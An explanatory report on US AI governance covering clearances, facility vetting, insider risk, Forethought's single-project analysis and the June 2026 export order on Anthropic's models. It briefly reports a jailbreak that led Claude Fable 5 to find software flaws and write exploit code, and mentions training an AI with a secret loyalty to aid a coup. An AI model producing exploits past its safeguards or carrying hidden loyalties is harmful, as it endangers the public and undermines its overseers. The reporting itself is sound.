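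Nolan reports that some small and open-source developers fear Washington's framework could push customers towards "government-approved" closed models. Companies that were not in the briefing may not volunteer for review because they do not know enough about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

Open models are currently exempt. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models and is not to be read as restricting open models after release. Mitchell's sources said officials were considering whether to include open models later. The exemption spares developers of open models a review, but it may also leave them without a government seal that customers come to expect.

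### When a mistake cannot be undone

Irreversible mistakes are the hardest problem for the open-development position, because nobody can recall open weights. Khan notes that the developer also cannot observe what happens to the model after release, so a duty to report incidents would not work.

Adding participants reduces risk when any one of them can catch an error, but increases it when any one of them can make an error that nobody can reverse. Suppose five groups examine a model, and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Now suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a model that causes irreversible harm. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. In practice, groups share methods and blind spots, which would make both effects smaller.

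Advocates of open models reply that releasing a model adds little danger if it adds nothing to what people can already download. They add that closed weights, like open ones, can't be recalled once a thief has copied them. Open models also help defenders, they say, who can run them on their own machines without waiting for approval from a company or an official.

These are good reasons to leave most open models alone. They apply less well to the first model with a new and dangerous capability, because no equivalent is available yet and attackers would get it at the same time as defenders. The natural answer would be to test such a model before release, but anyone who makes release depend on the result has accepted that some models need a gate. Their disagreement with Trahan would then be about how many models need one and who should run it.

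### Forethought's analysis of a single project

Forethought's paper on a single Western AGI project gives the most systematic account of what would change if the companies merged, though its researchers call it a rough research note.

A merger would end racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. It would also end what Forethought calls "races to the top", in which companies scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. Pooling the West's chips might speed up American work, and a larger lead over China would leave more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But bureaucracy might cancel out the added speed. Pausing might also be politically hard for a project founded to beat China, however large its lead.

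Forethought distinguishes between things to protect that multiply with the number of AI projects and those that grow with the projects' total size. A very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Merging projects might also do more to keep model weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which would try harder to steal them.

Forethought's main concern is power, which a merger would concentrate in three ways:

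- The project would have no Western competitor able to challenge it or expose its misconduct.
- It would have less reason to sell its best AI to everyone else, so the gap between the project and the public would grow.
- It would work more closely with the government, since a president can give one project far more attention than five.

Together these changes would make a coup easier. Someone could train the AI to have a secret loyalty, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice. Lawmakers could require the project to share its models and submit to checks, but the project might ignore these requirements once it was powerful enough. A company with competitors, by contrast, has to keep selling good products even if it ignores its charter.

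The tentative conclusion against a single project rests on premises that a reader could reject:

- China would respond to a merger by speeding up and stealing more.
- The US government could secure several projects, or make the companies do so.
- Regulation could restrain the worst racing between companies.
- Nobody has yet designed checks strong enough to bind a single project.
- Concentrated power is a greater danger than the risks a merger might reduce. The researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10%.

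The last premise matters a great deal. Someone who put that chance at 50% could accept most of Forethought's reasoning about power and still want a single project, if they believed it would be more careful. The premise about security is also open to doubt, because RAND found that companies may be unable on their own to keep out determined states. Forethought's answer depends on the government helping several companies at once, which would be expensive but would not require merging them.

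Forethought also disputes the claim that rising costs make a single project inevitable, since high costs can reduce the number of developers and still leave more than one. If training AGI cost $100 billion and the market for it were worth $250 billion, two companies that split the market would each earn $125 billion and cover their costs.

Some designs fall between a single central project and many independent developers. A central project could train and test the base model, then share it with many companies that adapt it and compete to sell it. Alternatively, several developers could keep working but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

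However, the approval body would bring back part of the problem. Five companies become less independent if they all need permission from one office, because an official who controlled the permits could pressure all of them without merging any. Forethought's argument about power therefore applies to the number of bodies making the decisions as well as the number of developers.

### The four positions compared

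Few of these writers answer every question in the table, so some entries are inferences from their wider arguments.

| | Single national project | Guarded private companies | Civilian oversight | Open development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may work? | A vetted team at secure sites | For high-risk models, staff with government clearance | Anyone a company hires; clearances for classified tests | Anyone |
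| Who reviews models? | The project's leaders and an expert board | Government auditors, for high-risk models | A civilian agency with published criteria; supporters disagree about a veto | Developers, competitors and outside researchers; government tests are voluntary |
| Who gets contracts? | Companies that join the project | Companies that meet the security rules | Companies whose models have undergone a recognised evaluation | Any company that makes a good offer, with no approved list |
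| What may be published? | Very little at first; civilian uses later | Low-risk work; high-risk models and methods stay secret | Rules, safety reports and test findings, with sensitive details removed | Almost anything, including weights |
| Who checks the gatekeeper? | Congress and a board with legal powers | A task force of executives, scientists and officials | Congress, courts, outside auditors and the public | Courts and competitors, with few gatekeepers to check |

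## How clearances decide who can work and where

All the plans for guarded AI sites depend on someone deciding which people to trust. The United States already uses security clearances, developed for defence and intelligence work, to decide this. A developer that wants classified government work will usually need clearances for both its staff and the company itself. Arnold's plan for high-risk models would extend clearances to much of frontier AI development.

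### How a person gets a clearance

Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own initiative. The process has five steps:

1. **Sponsorship.** A federal agency, or a company that already has a facility clearance, states that the person's job requires access to classified information. It also states the level, usually Secret or Top Secret.
2. **Questionnaire.** The applicant fills in a long form about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Knowingly giving a false answer is a federal crime.
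3. **Investigation.** The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of this work, checks police, credit and other records. For higher clearances, investigators also interview the applicant, as well as friends, neighbours, employers and colleagues.
4. **Adjudication.** An official compares the findings with a set of national guidelines and decides whether to grant the clearance.
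5. **Continuous vetting.** Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. Under the older system, the government reinvestigated people only every five or ten years.

The need-to-know rule still applies to everyone who passes, and some intelligence, known as sensitive compartmented information, requires a further approval.

Continuous vetting can catch a problem years earlier than the old system could, but employers may not know what happens after a check raises an alert. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors complained about this and that DCSA has begun gathering more information on how its staff resolve alerts.

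### How officials judge an applicant

Adjudicators follow Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD-4, which sets out 13 guidelines. They cover four broad subjects:

- Loyalty: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, and preference for another country.
- Conduct: honesty and reliability, crime, sexual behaviour, and outside activities such as work for a foreign organisation.
- Personal difficulties: money, alcohol, drugs, and psychological conditions that affect judgement.
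- Handling of information: past treatment of protected information, and misuse of computers.

A problem under one guideline does not automatically disqualify someone. The adjudicator considers how serious it was, how long ago it was and whether it is likely to recur, and then judges the person as a whole. If doubt remains, SEAD-4 requires the adjudicator to refuse the clearance.

Suppose an American AI researcher with parents in Shanghai applies for a clearance. The adjudicator may have no doubts about her loyalty and still worry that Chinese officials could threaten her parents to pressure her. Her home, career and children in the United States would count in her favour, but her own good conduct cannot remove the risk. A researcher with no relatives abroad would not raise this concern.

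Drug use is a more common difficulty for technology workers. For *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis, the Institute for Law & AI interviewed specialists about the clearance system. The specialists said that some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others may disregard it after several years. Some agencies appear to grant waivers to people they badly need, but without consistent standards. An engineer could therefore pass at one agency and fail at another, even though both follow the same national guidelines.

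### The citizenship rule

Only US citizens can hold a personnel clearance, which excludes permanent residents regardless of their skills or how long they have lived in the country. Naturalised and dual citizens are eligible, although the adjudicator will look at their foreign ties.

The main exception for company staff is the Limited Access Authorization. Officials may grant one to a foreign citizen who has an unusual skill that a specific government contract urgently needs, if no suitable American is readily available. Officials must also be able to investigate the person's past ten years. The authorisation covers only specified information, no higher than Secret, that the government would be willing to release to the person's own country, so in practice it excludes citizens of China.

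The Institute for Law & AI considers the citizenship rule a barrier to clearing important talent. The foreign-born share of AI researchers overstates the number of people the rule excludes, since many immigrants have become citizens. But adjudicators can't weigh a lack of citizenship against other evidence about a person, as they can with concerns such as a debt or a foreign relative.

### How long it takes and what it costs

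According to the Institute for Law & AI, a Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information takes at least six months, and often a year or more. A new Top Secret clearance costs more than $5,000, which a government agency pays even when the applicant works for a private company.

The institute found that even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months. If an agency finished hiring an expert before starting a Top Secret investigation that took six to twelve months, the expert would wait nine to eighteen months to begin classified work. Agencies can shorten the wait by running the two processes at the same time or by granting an interim clearance, which lets someone start after an initial review. Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict holders so heavily that they can do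 little useful work.

The delays favour people who already have clearances. A contractor's employee generally keeps a clearance while the job requires it, but someone who has gone more than 24 months without access needs a new one. Agencies are supposed to accept one another's clearances, but transfers can take weeks or months. A company with urgent classified work therefore has good reason to hire someone from another cleared company, even if an uncleared candidate would be a better engineer.

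Official statistics on processing times are unreliable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 63% of the clearance statistics from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were inaccurate or incomplete, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Clearance Office's Numbers Are Mostly Wrong* (2026). One error in the timing data lasted from 2020 to 2024. The institute's ranges are also rough because they rely partly on interviews, but they at least match what practitioners describe.

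The government hopes that AI will speed up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" that are then brought to a human. AI would help most with searching computerised records, and less with interviews or difficult judgements about someone's family abroad. In September, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

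### How a company gets a facility clearance

The rules for company clearances are in a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117. A company needs a sponsor, which must be either a government agency or a company that already has a clearance and wants to share classified work with it. The sponsor must show a genuine need for access, so a start-up cannot get a clearance merely because it hopes to win classified contracts later.

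The company must be organised under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. The senior manager in charge, the security officer and the official who runs the programme for detecting insider threats must be US citizens with clearances at the same level as the company's. One person may hold more than one of these roles. The other directors and executives must either get clearances or formally give up access to the classified work.

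The company also has to disclose, on a government form, any foreign holding of 5% or more in a class of its shares, any foreign citizens among its directors and senior managers, and any foreign debts and income. Officials then decide whether a foreign interest has the power, even if it has never used it, to influence the company in a way that could expose classified information.

Foreign investment does not necessarily rule out a clearance, but the company may have to change how it is run. The remedy depends on how much control the investor has:

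- **No right to choose a director.** The board can usually pass a resolution that shuts the investor out of classified matters.
- **A seat on the board, but no control.** The company signs a security control agreement, which adds at least one cleared outside director and a board committee for security.
- **Control of the company.** A special security agreement imposes stricter limits, and the company may need further government approval to see the most sensitive information, including Top Secret material.
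- **Control that the government finds too risky.** The foreign owner hands its voting rights to cleared US citizens under a proxy agreement or a voting trust. It can still receive the profits but has little say in the business.

These rules can be awkward for AI start-ups because venture capital funds often manage money from several countries. Founders may not know who all of a fund's investors are, and the fund may have promised not to tell them.

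Finally, the company needs somewhere to do the work. If its staff work only at a government site, it may not need secure premises of its own. Otherwise, officials must approve its storage, rooms and computer network. Rooms for sensitive compartmented information need features such as alarms, controlled entry and protection against eavesdropping. Meeting these requirements is manageable for a few analysts with laptops, but much harder for a company that wants to train a large model on classified data, because all of the thousands of chips it uses would have to be inside the approved system.

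### The contract and clearance circle

A company needs classified work to justify a facility clearance, but agencies often want bidders to have a clearance already. An agency can get around this by sponsoring a promising company during the bidding or after choosing it. However, the agency must then wait for the clearance, while a cleared competitor could start immediately, so an official with an urgent deadline has little reason to sponsor an uncleared company.

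A start-up can also become a subcontractor to a large cleared company, which then acts as its sponsor. This is useful, but it lets established contractors help decide which newcomers can enter their market. The large company might instead license the start-up's model and have its own cleared staff run it. The start-up would earn some money, but the agency would still depend on the established contractor.

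### A start-up and an established contractor compared

Suppose an AI start-up has 40 employees, 15 of them foreign citizens. A foreign venture fund owns 12% of its shares and appoints one of its five directors. An agency wants the start-up to adapt its model for a Top Secret project that needs ten engineers. The dates and costs below are assumptions to show how the steps fit together, not official averages.

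In month 0, the agency sponsors the start-up. The company files its ownership papers, and three of its senior officials apply for Top Secret clearances. If the chief executive is one of the 15 foreign citizens, the company must put an American in charge before it can continue. Because the foreign fund has a board seat, the company also negotiates a security control agreement and recruits an outside director. It gets its facility clearance in month 8.

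The start-up can now sponsor its engineers. It has 25 American employees, including the three officials, so it has to find the ten engineers among the other 22. Some of them work in sales or finance, and a few engineers do not want to disclose their drug use to the government. The ten who apply receive their clearances in month 17, by which time the company has built a secure room. The government takes two more months to approve the room and its network, and the first classified task begins in month 19.

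The agency could accept interim clearances and let the engineers work at its own site. If the interim clearances took three months, work could begin in month 11.

A large contractor already has a facility clearance, secure rooms and hundreds of cleared engineers. It chooses ten of these engineers, the agency confirms that they need the information, and work begins within a month.

| | Start-up | Large contractor |
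|---|---|---|
| New clearances needed for managers and engineers | 13 | 0 |
| Government's cost for those clearances | More than $65,000 | None |
| Security officer until work begins, at $180,000 a year | $285,000 | Already employed |
| Secure room and network | $700,000 | Already built |
| Legal work on foreign ownership | $115,000 | None |
| First classified task | Month 19, or month 11 with shortcuts | Month 1 |

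The start-up spends $1.1 million before it begins work. That would use up more than half of a $2 million contract, whereas the large contractor can spread its security costs over many contracts. The 15 foreign employees can keep working on the commercial product, but they can't help fix the classified version, even if they wrote the code that failed.

The example leaves out the time needed to award the contract. The Institute for Law & AI cites an estimate that federal agencies can take up to two years to select a vendor, by which time the technology they wanted is often out of date. AI models improve so quickly that even if the contract were awarded quickly, a 19-month wait could leave the agency with an outdated model.

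The effect on centralisation is therefore mostly indirect. The clearance system makes classified contracts much cheaper for companies that are already cleared, though it does not limit how many companies may train frontier models. It also reduces the number of people who can do classified work, and any company that depends on these contracts has a reason to prefer American applicants.

### Vetting help and the expert reserve under NSPM-11

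The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump on 5 June, tried to bring private AI expertise closer to the security agencies. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies that want help protecting advanced AI. The help may include checking personnel, sharing threat intelligence, testing defences and securing data centres.

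This offer could fill a gap, because a company can call an applicant's former employer but cannot search intelligence files for links to a foreign spy service. *AI Security Priorities*, a study by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and specialists in AI and security. Its priorities include personnel vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, although participants did not rate this among the ten most important areas.

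The memorandum does not explain what officials would check, what standard they would use or how an applicant could challenge a mistake. In the formal clearance process, an applicant who is refused can usually learn the reasons and respond. Companies would join an informal partnership voluntarily, but the people they want to hire might have no choice about being checked. An official might advise a company not to hire someone, and the applicant might never know why the company withdrew its offer.

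The memorandum also required officials to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government by the same deadline. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the reserve's members as top experts, but neither document specifies their pay, their legal status or whether they would get clearances in advance.

Those details will determine whether the reserve would be useful in an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI had proposed a similar corps whose members would keep their normal jobs, get clearances before a crisis and train together regularly. They would receive pay and job protection like military reservists. If a stolen model began attacking hospital networks, cleared reservists could start work within days, whereas the government might need months to clear other experts.

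Even with clearances, many AI researchers could have a conflict of interest when they work for the government, because they own shares or stock options in their employers. Few would want to sell these holdings for a few weeks of service. One existing scheme for borrowing outside experts excludes people from for-profit companies, where much of the relevant expertise is. The citizenship rule would also keep many foreign researchers off the most sensitive cases, though the reserve could give them unclassified work.

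ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, describes a provision in Congress's Intelligence Authorization Act for an "AI Security Playbook" that would cover clearance decisions, insider threats and the protection of model weights. The site predicts a surge in demand for cleared AI specialists, from which it would profit. But companies would need more cleared staff if the government applied its rules for classified programmes to advanced AI.

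### How AI companies vet their own staff

A company sets its own standard for background checks, and passing one, however thorough, does not give an employee a clearance or the right to see classified information. An uncleared company may hire foreign citizens, subject to export law, and can move a new employee onto sensitive commercial work in days.

Private employers also face limits that the government does not. They generally cannot reject a permanent resident because of citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Federal law also stops most of them from using lie detector tests on applicants, whereas intelligence agencies use them routinely. A frontier developer therefore couldn't copy the government's system in full.

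Developers have instead recruited people and adopted methods from intelligence agencies. Constantin cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former NSA director sits on its board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

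The companies also restrict access within their offices. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to separate sensitive areas, according to the same report. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These limits resemble the government's need-to-know rule, since seniority alone does not give someone access.

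Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs, and that foreign states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined. Identity checks can help detect false applicants but do little to protect employees who are threatened later, so companies also monitor behaviour and restrict what each person can access.

### The OpenAI recording case

Insider risk became much more prominent in October 2026, when prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with trying to secretly record conversations in a company conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint describes a recorder concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Existing cameras had shown Alfozan near the room, which he was not authorised to use, about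 half a dozen times in September. OpenAI then put a camera inside the room, which the FBI alleges filmed him checking behind the television.

OpenAI fired him and reported no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint did not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

A judge initially refused Alfozan bail because he might flee. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors had pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. The same judge allowed his release on 24 November on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) adds that he was to pay half and three long-term friends would guarantee the rest.

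Alfozan's lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation had finished. By 3 December they were asking a judge to revoke his bond, while his lawyer said he had followed all its conditions, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The public evidence so far supports concern about employees' access to sensitive conversations, but it does not establish that a foreign government was involved.

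The case is also weak evidence for requiring clearances throughout the industry. The citizenship rule would have kept Alfozan out of a cleared job, but it would have excluded every other foreign engineer at OpenAI too. Clearances do not stop all insiders. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA files in 2013, and Jack Teixeira, who posted Pentagon secrets online a decade later, were both American citizens with Top Secret clearances. After the arrest, researchers recommended tighter limits on staff access to DiMolfetta and Croxton. Those limits would apply to citizens and foreigners alike, and a company could introduce them without waiting for a government investigation.

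## How export controls reach models and foreign staff

A frontier developer that never takes classified work can ignore the clearance system, but it still has to obey US export law, which also covers some unclassified technology. A company can break this law without sending anything abroad. If an engineer in San Francisco gives controlled technology to a colleague from India, the law treats this as an export to India. In June 2026 the government used this principle to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from two of the company's models.

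### Two sets of export rules

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations contain exceptions that let companies release some controlled technology to people from partner countries without a licence.

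The State Department administers the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, other defence articles and the technical data behind them. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* (2020) explains that almost every export of an item on the US Munitions List needs a licence, and that the department generally refuses licences for countries under a US arms embargo. Teaching a foreigner how to design such an item also counts as an export, even if the teaching is only spoken.

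Neither set of rules covers everything a scientist might discuss. The EAR, for example, exclude fundamental research intended for publication. This exclusion helps universities but does little for a frontier developer that keeps its best methods secret.

### Deemed exports and individual licences

Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export. The EAR treat the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A Chinese-born engineer who has since become a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian.

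US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules. A researcher with a green card can receive controlled technology at work but cannot get a security clearance. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, the order did not apply to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy because he held a green card, despite a rumour in June 2026 that he could not use his own employer's models.

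If a foreign employee needs controlled technology and no exception applies, the company must apply for a licence for that one person. As Khawam and Schnabel describe the process, the company submits the employee's résumé, and officials assess the risk of diversion, meaning that the technology ends up somewhere it should not. They can attach conditions to an approval. Until they decide, the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work.

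Chinese citizens have the most difficulty. The EAR exceptions for partner countries do not cover them, so they need individual licences more often. Under ITAR, State Department policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, so even an excellent record is unlikely to help.

### When a model's answer is controlled information

Export officials designed these rules for transfers of things that already exist, such as blueprints or source code, but a language model can produce new technical information on request. Just Security, a law and policy site, gives the example of someone in a restricted country who gets an American company's model to write code for a missile guidance system. The user never obtains the model's weights, but US law may forbid the company to export the answer.

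The legal argument depends on how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define "technology", which includes information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The definition applies regardless of where the information comes from. Most answers from a model would not qualify, so a company would have to judge them one at a time.

The same problem arises inside a developer's offices. Testers check whether a model could help build a biological weapon by trying to get it to help. If they succeed, the model's answer may be controlled information, and showing it to a foreign colleague may count as an export. According to Lawfare, even an informal conversation with a foreign national about how a model could help weaponise anthrax might need government authorisation under ITAR. Safety testing is therefore one of the legally riskier jobs for a foreign employee, even though its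 purpose is to prevent misuse.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Before 2026, the government applied export controls mainly to the chips that train AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces how these controls expanded from tighter limits on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 to a January 2025 framework that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time. The Trump administration abandoned that framework in May 2025, but the law that authorised it remained in force.

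Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

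Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with senior officials that the problem was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required the company to have a licence, until further notice, to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A source told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

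Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no evidence for this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

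The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An IP address may show roughly where someone is, but not their nationality. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for every customer.

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too. NDTV's *US Order on AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, relaying reporting by The New York Times, said many workers were still unclear about the reasons nearly a week later. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

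### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. He said the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness".

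Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could exploit the flaw as Fable had. If those tests are right, blocking Fable did not keep this technique from China. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it named the models, which made the claim easier to challenge. CAISI agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of something worse.

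### How the controls ended

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that appropriate safeguards were now in place. For another four days, Anthropic's foreign employees still needed a licence to use Fable 5, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

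Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, expressly including deemed exports. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, while Anthropic kept working with the government on who else should get Mythos 5.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments built on work already under way. Executive Order 14409 had made early access voluntary only ten days before the letter, but Anthropic made its promises after the government had shown it could take a product off the market.

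### Whether access to a model is an export

The legal dispute is mostly about what the government can control. Control is easiest to justify for model weights, because they are the technology itself. A model's individual answers may also be subject to control if they contain controlled information. Lutnick's order went further and covered any access to the running models.

Fable users get replies but never see the weights. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release of it, according to Harvard Law Review. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary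 if BIS already had that power.

The government could reply that access lets a rival copy what a model can do through distillation, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. But BIS already accepts a similar risk with software. The deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

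The order's breadth is also hard to defend. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this. He also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from two Democratic and two Republican House members, asks whether he carried out the consultation and public notice that the law requires for such technology.

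Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the legal framework plausible at first sight. Anthropic employees who worked directly with the weights probably did receive technology in the legal sense, so the order had a stronger legal basis for shutting out the company's own foreign researchers than for shutting out ordinary customers.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026), but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

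### The threat of another order

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to stop chip exports to particular Chinese buyers. They take effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation.

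In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and had not needed to. He expected the government to write more rules for frontier models. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026). A company deciding whether to join the voluntary review scheme could reasonably take that as a warning.

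Mayer Brown suggests making controls more predictable by having BIS publish the technical features that make a model subject to them. Developers could then check their models before release. In the meantime, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Reliable checks might keep a future order from shutting down a model for everyone, but they would also make it easier to enforce an order against foreigners alone.

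### Technology control plans

Chipmakers, defence contractors and universities have employed foreigners around controlled technology for decades. They usually use a technology control plan, which is a set of written procedures for who may see what and under which conditions. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

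Khawam and Schnabel want frontier developers to adopt such plans, but with logs of employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Recording who opened a controlled file, as an aerospace company can, would not be enough, because a model can generate controlled information that was never in any file. The logs would discourage misuse and help the developer report violations.

They would also match the amount of vetting to the damage each employee could do:

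| Employee | Access | Vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Approved AI tools for everyday work | Immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people |
| Tester of dangerous capabilities | Unreleased models, or tests involving cyberattacks and weapons | The same checks, plus a review of travel, contacts and business ties in countries of concern |
| Holder of weights | The power to copy weights or switch off safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, a review of foreign influence and finances, and continuous vetting |

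A French engineer who uses an approved model to improve a billing system would pass the basic checks in the first row and start work. A British researcher who needs to move weights between data centres would go through a process close to government clearance, but the company would make the decision. No export list has had a specific entry for frontier weights since the government abandoned the 2025 framework. If BIS created one, she might need a licence.

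The third employee, a Chinese citizen, wants to test whether a model can help design chemical weapons. Even if the review finds no worrying contacts, the company cannot know in advance whether the model's answers will fall under the EAR, where it could apply for a licence, or under ITAR, where it should expect a refusal. Khawam and Schnabel think the company would probably have to keep him off tests that try to draw out weapons information. He could still use its models for other research.

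The plan makes the biggest difference at a large company. Consider a hypothetical developer with 1,000 technical staff, including 300 foreign persons. A ban like the June order would shut out all 300. Under the plan, if 80 employees test dangerous capabilities, another 20 can move weights, and foreign persons hold 30% of those jobs, then 30 foreign staff would need deeper vetting and some of them may need licences. The other 270 could keep working after a basic check. Fewer would avoid deeper vetting if most researchers needed access to unreleased models.

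### California's disclosure law

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where state law complicates deeper vetting. Under the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the nature and scope of the investigation, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy of the report.

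These rights protect job applicants from secret errors. But a report on possible links to a foreign intelligence service might reveal how investigators found those links. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from making such checks at all.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest two remedies. Under the vetting partnerships that President Trump ordered in June, the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's disclosure requirements for a short list of sensitive AI jobs. Either change would make vetting easier, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct.

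### How many researchers the rules could affect

According to Khawam and Schnabel, CSET found that as of July 2023 roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This figure overstates how many people the citizenship rule for clearances could affect, and it overstates the reach of deemed-export rules even more, because those rules also exempt permanent residents. The companies do not publish figures for their own staff.

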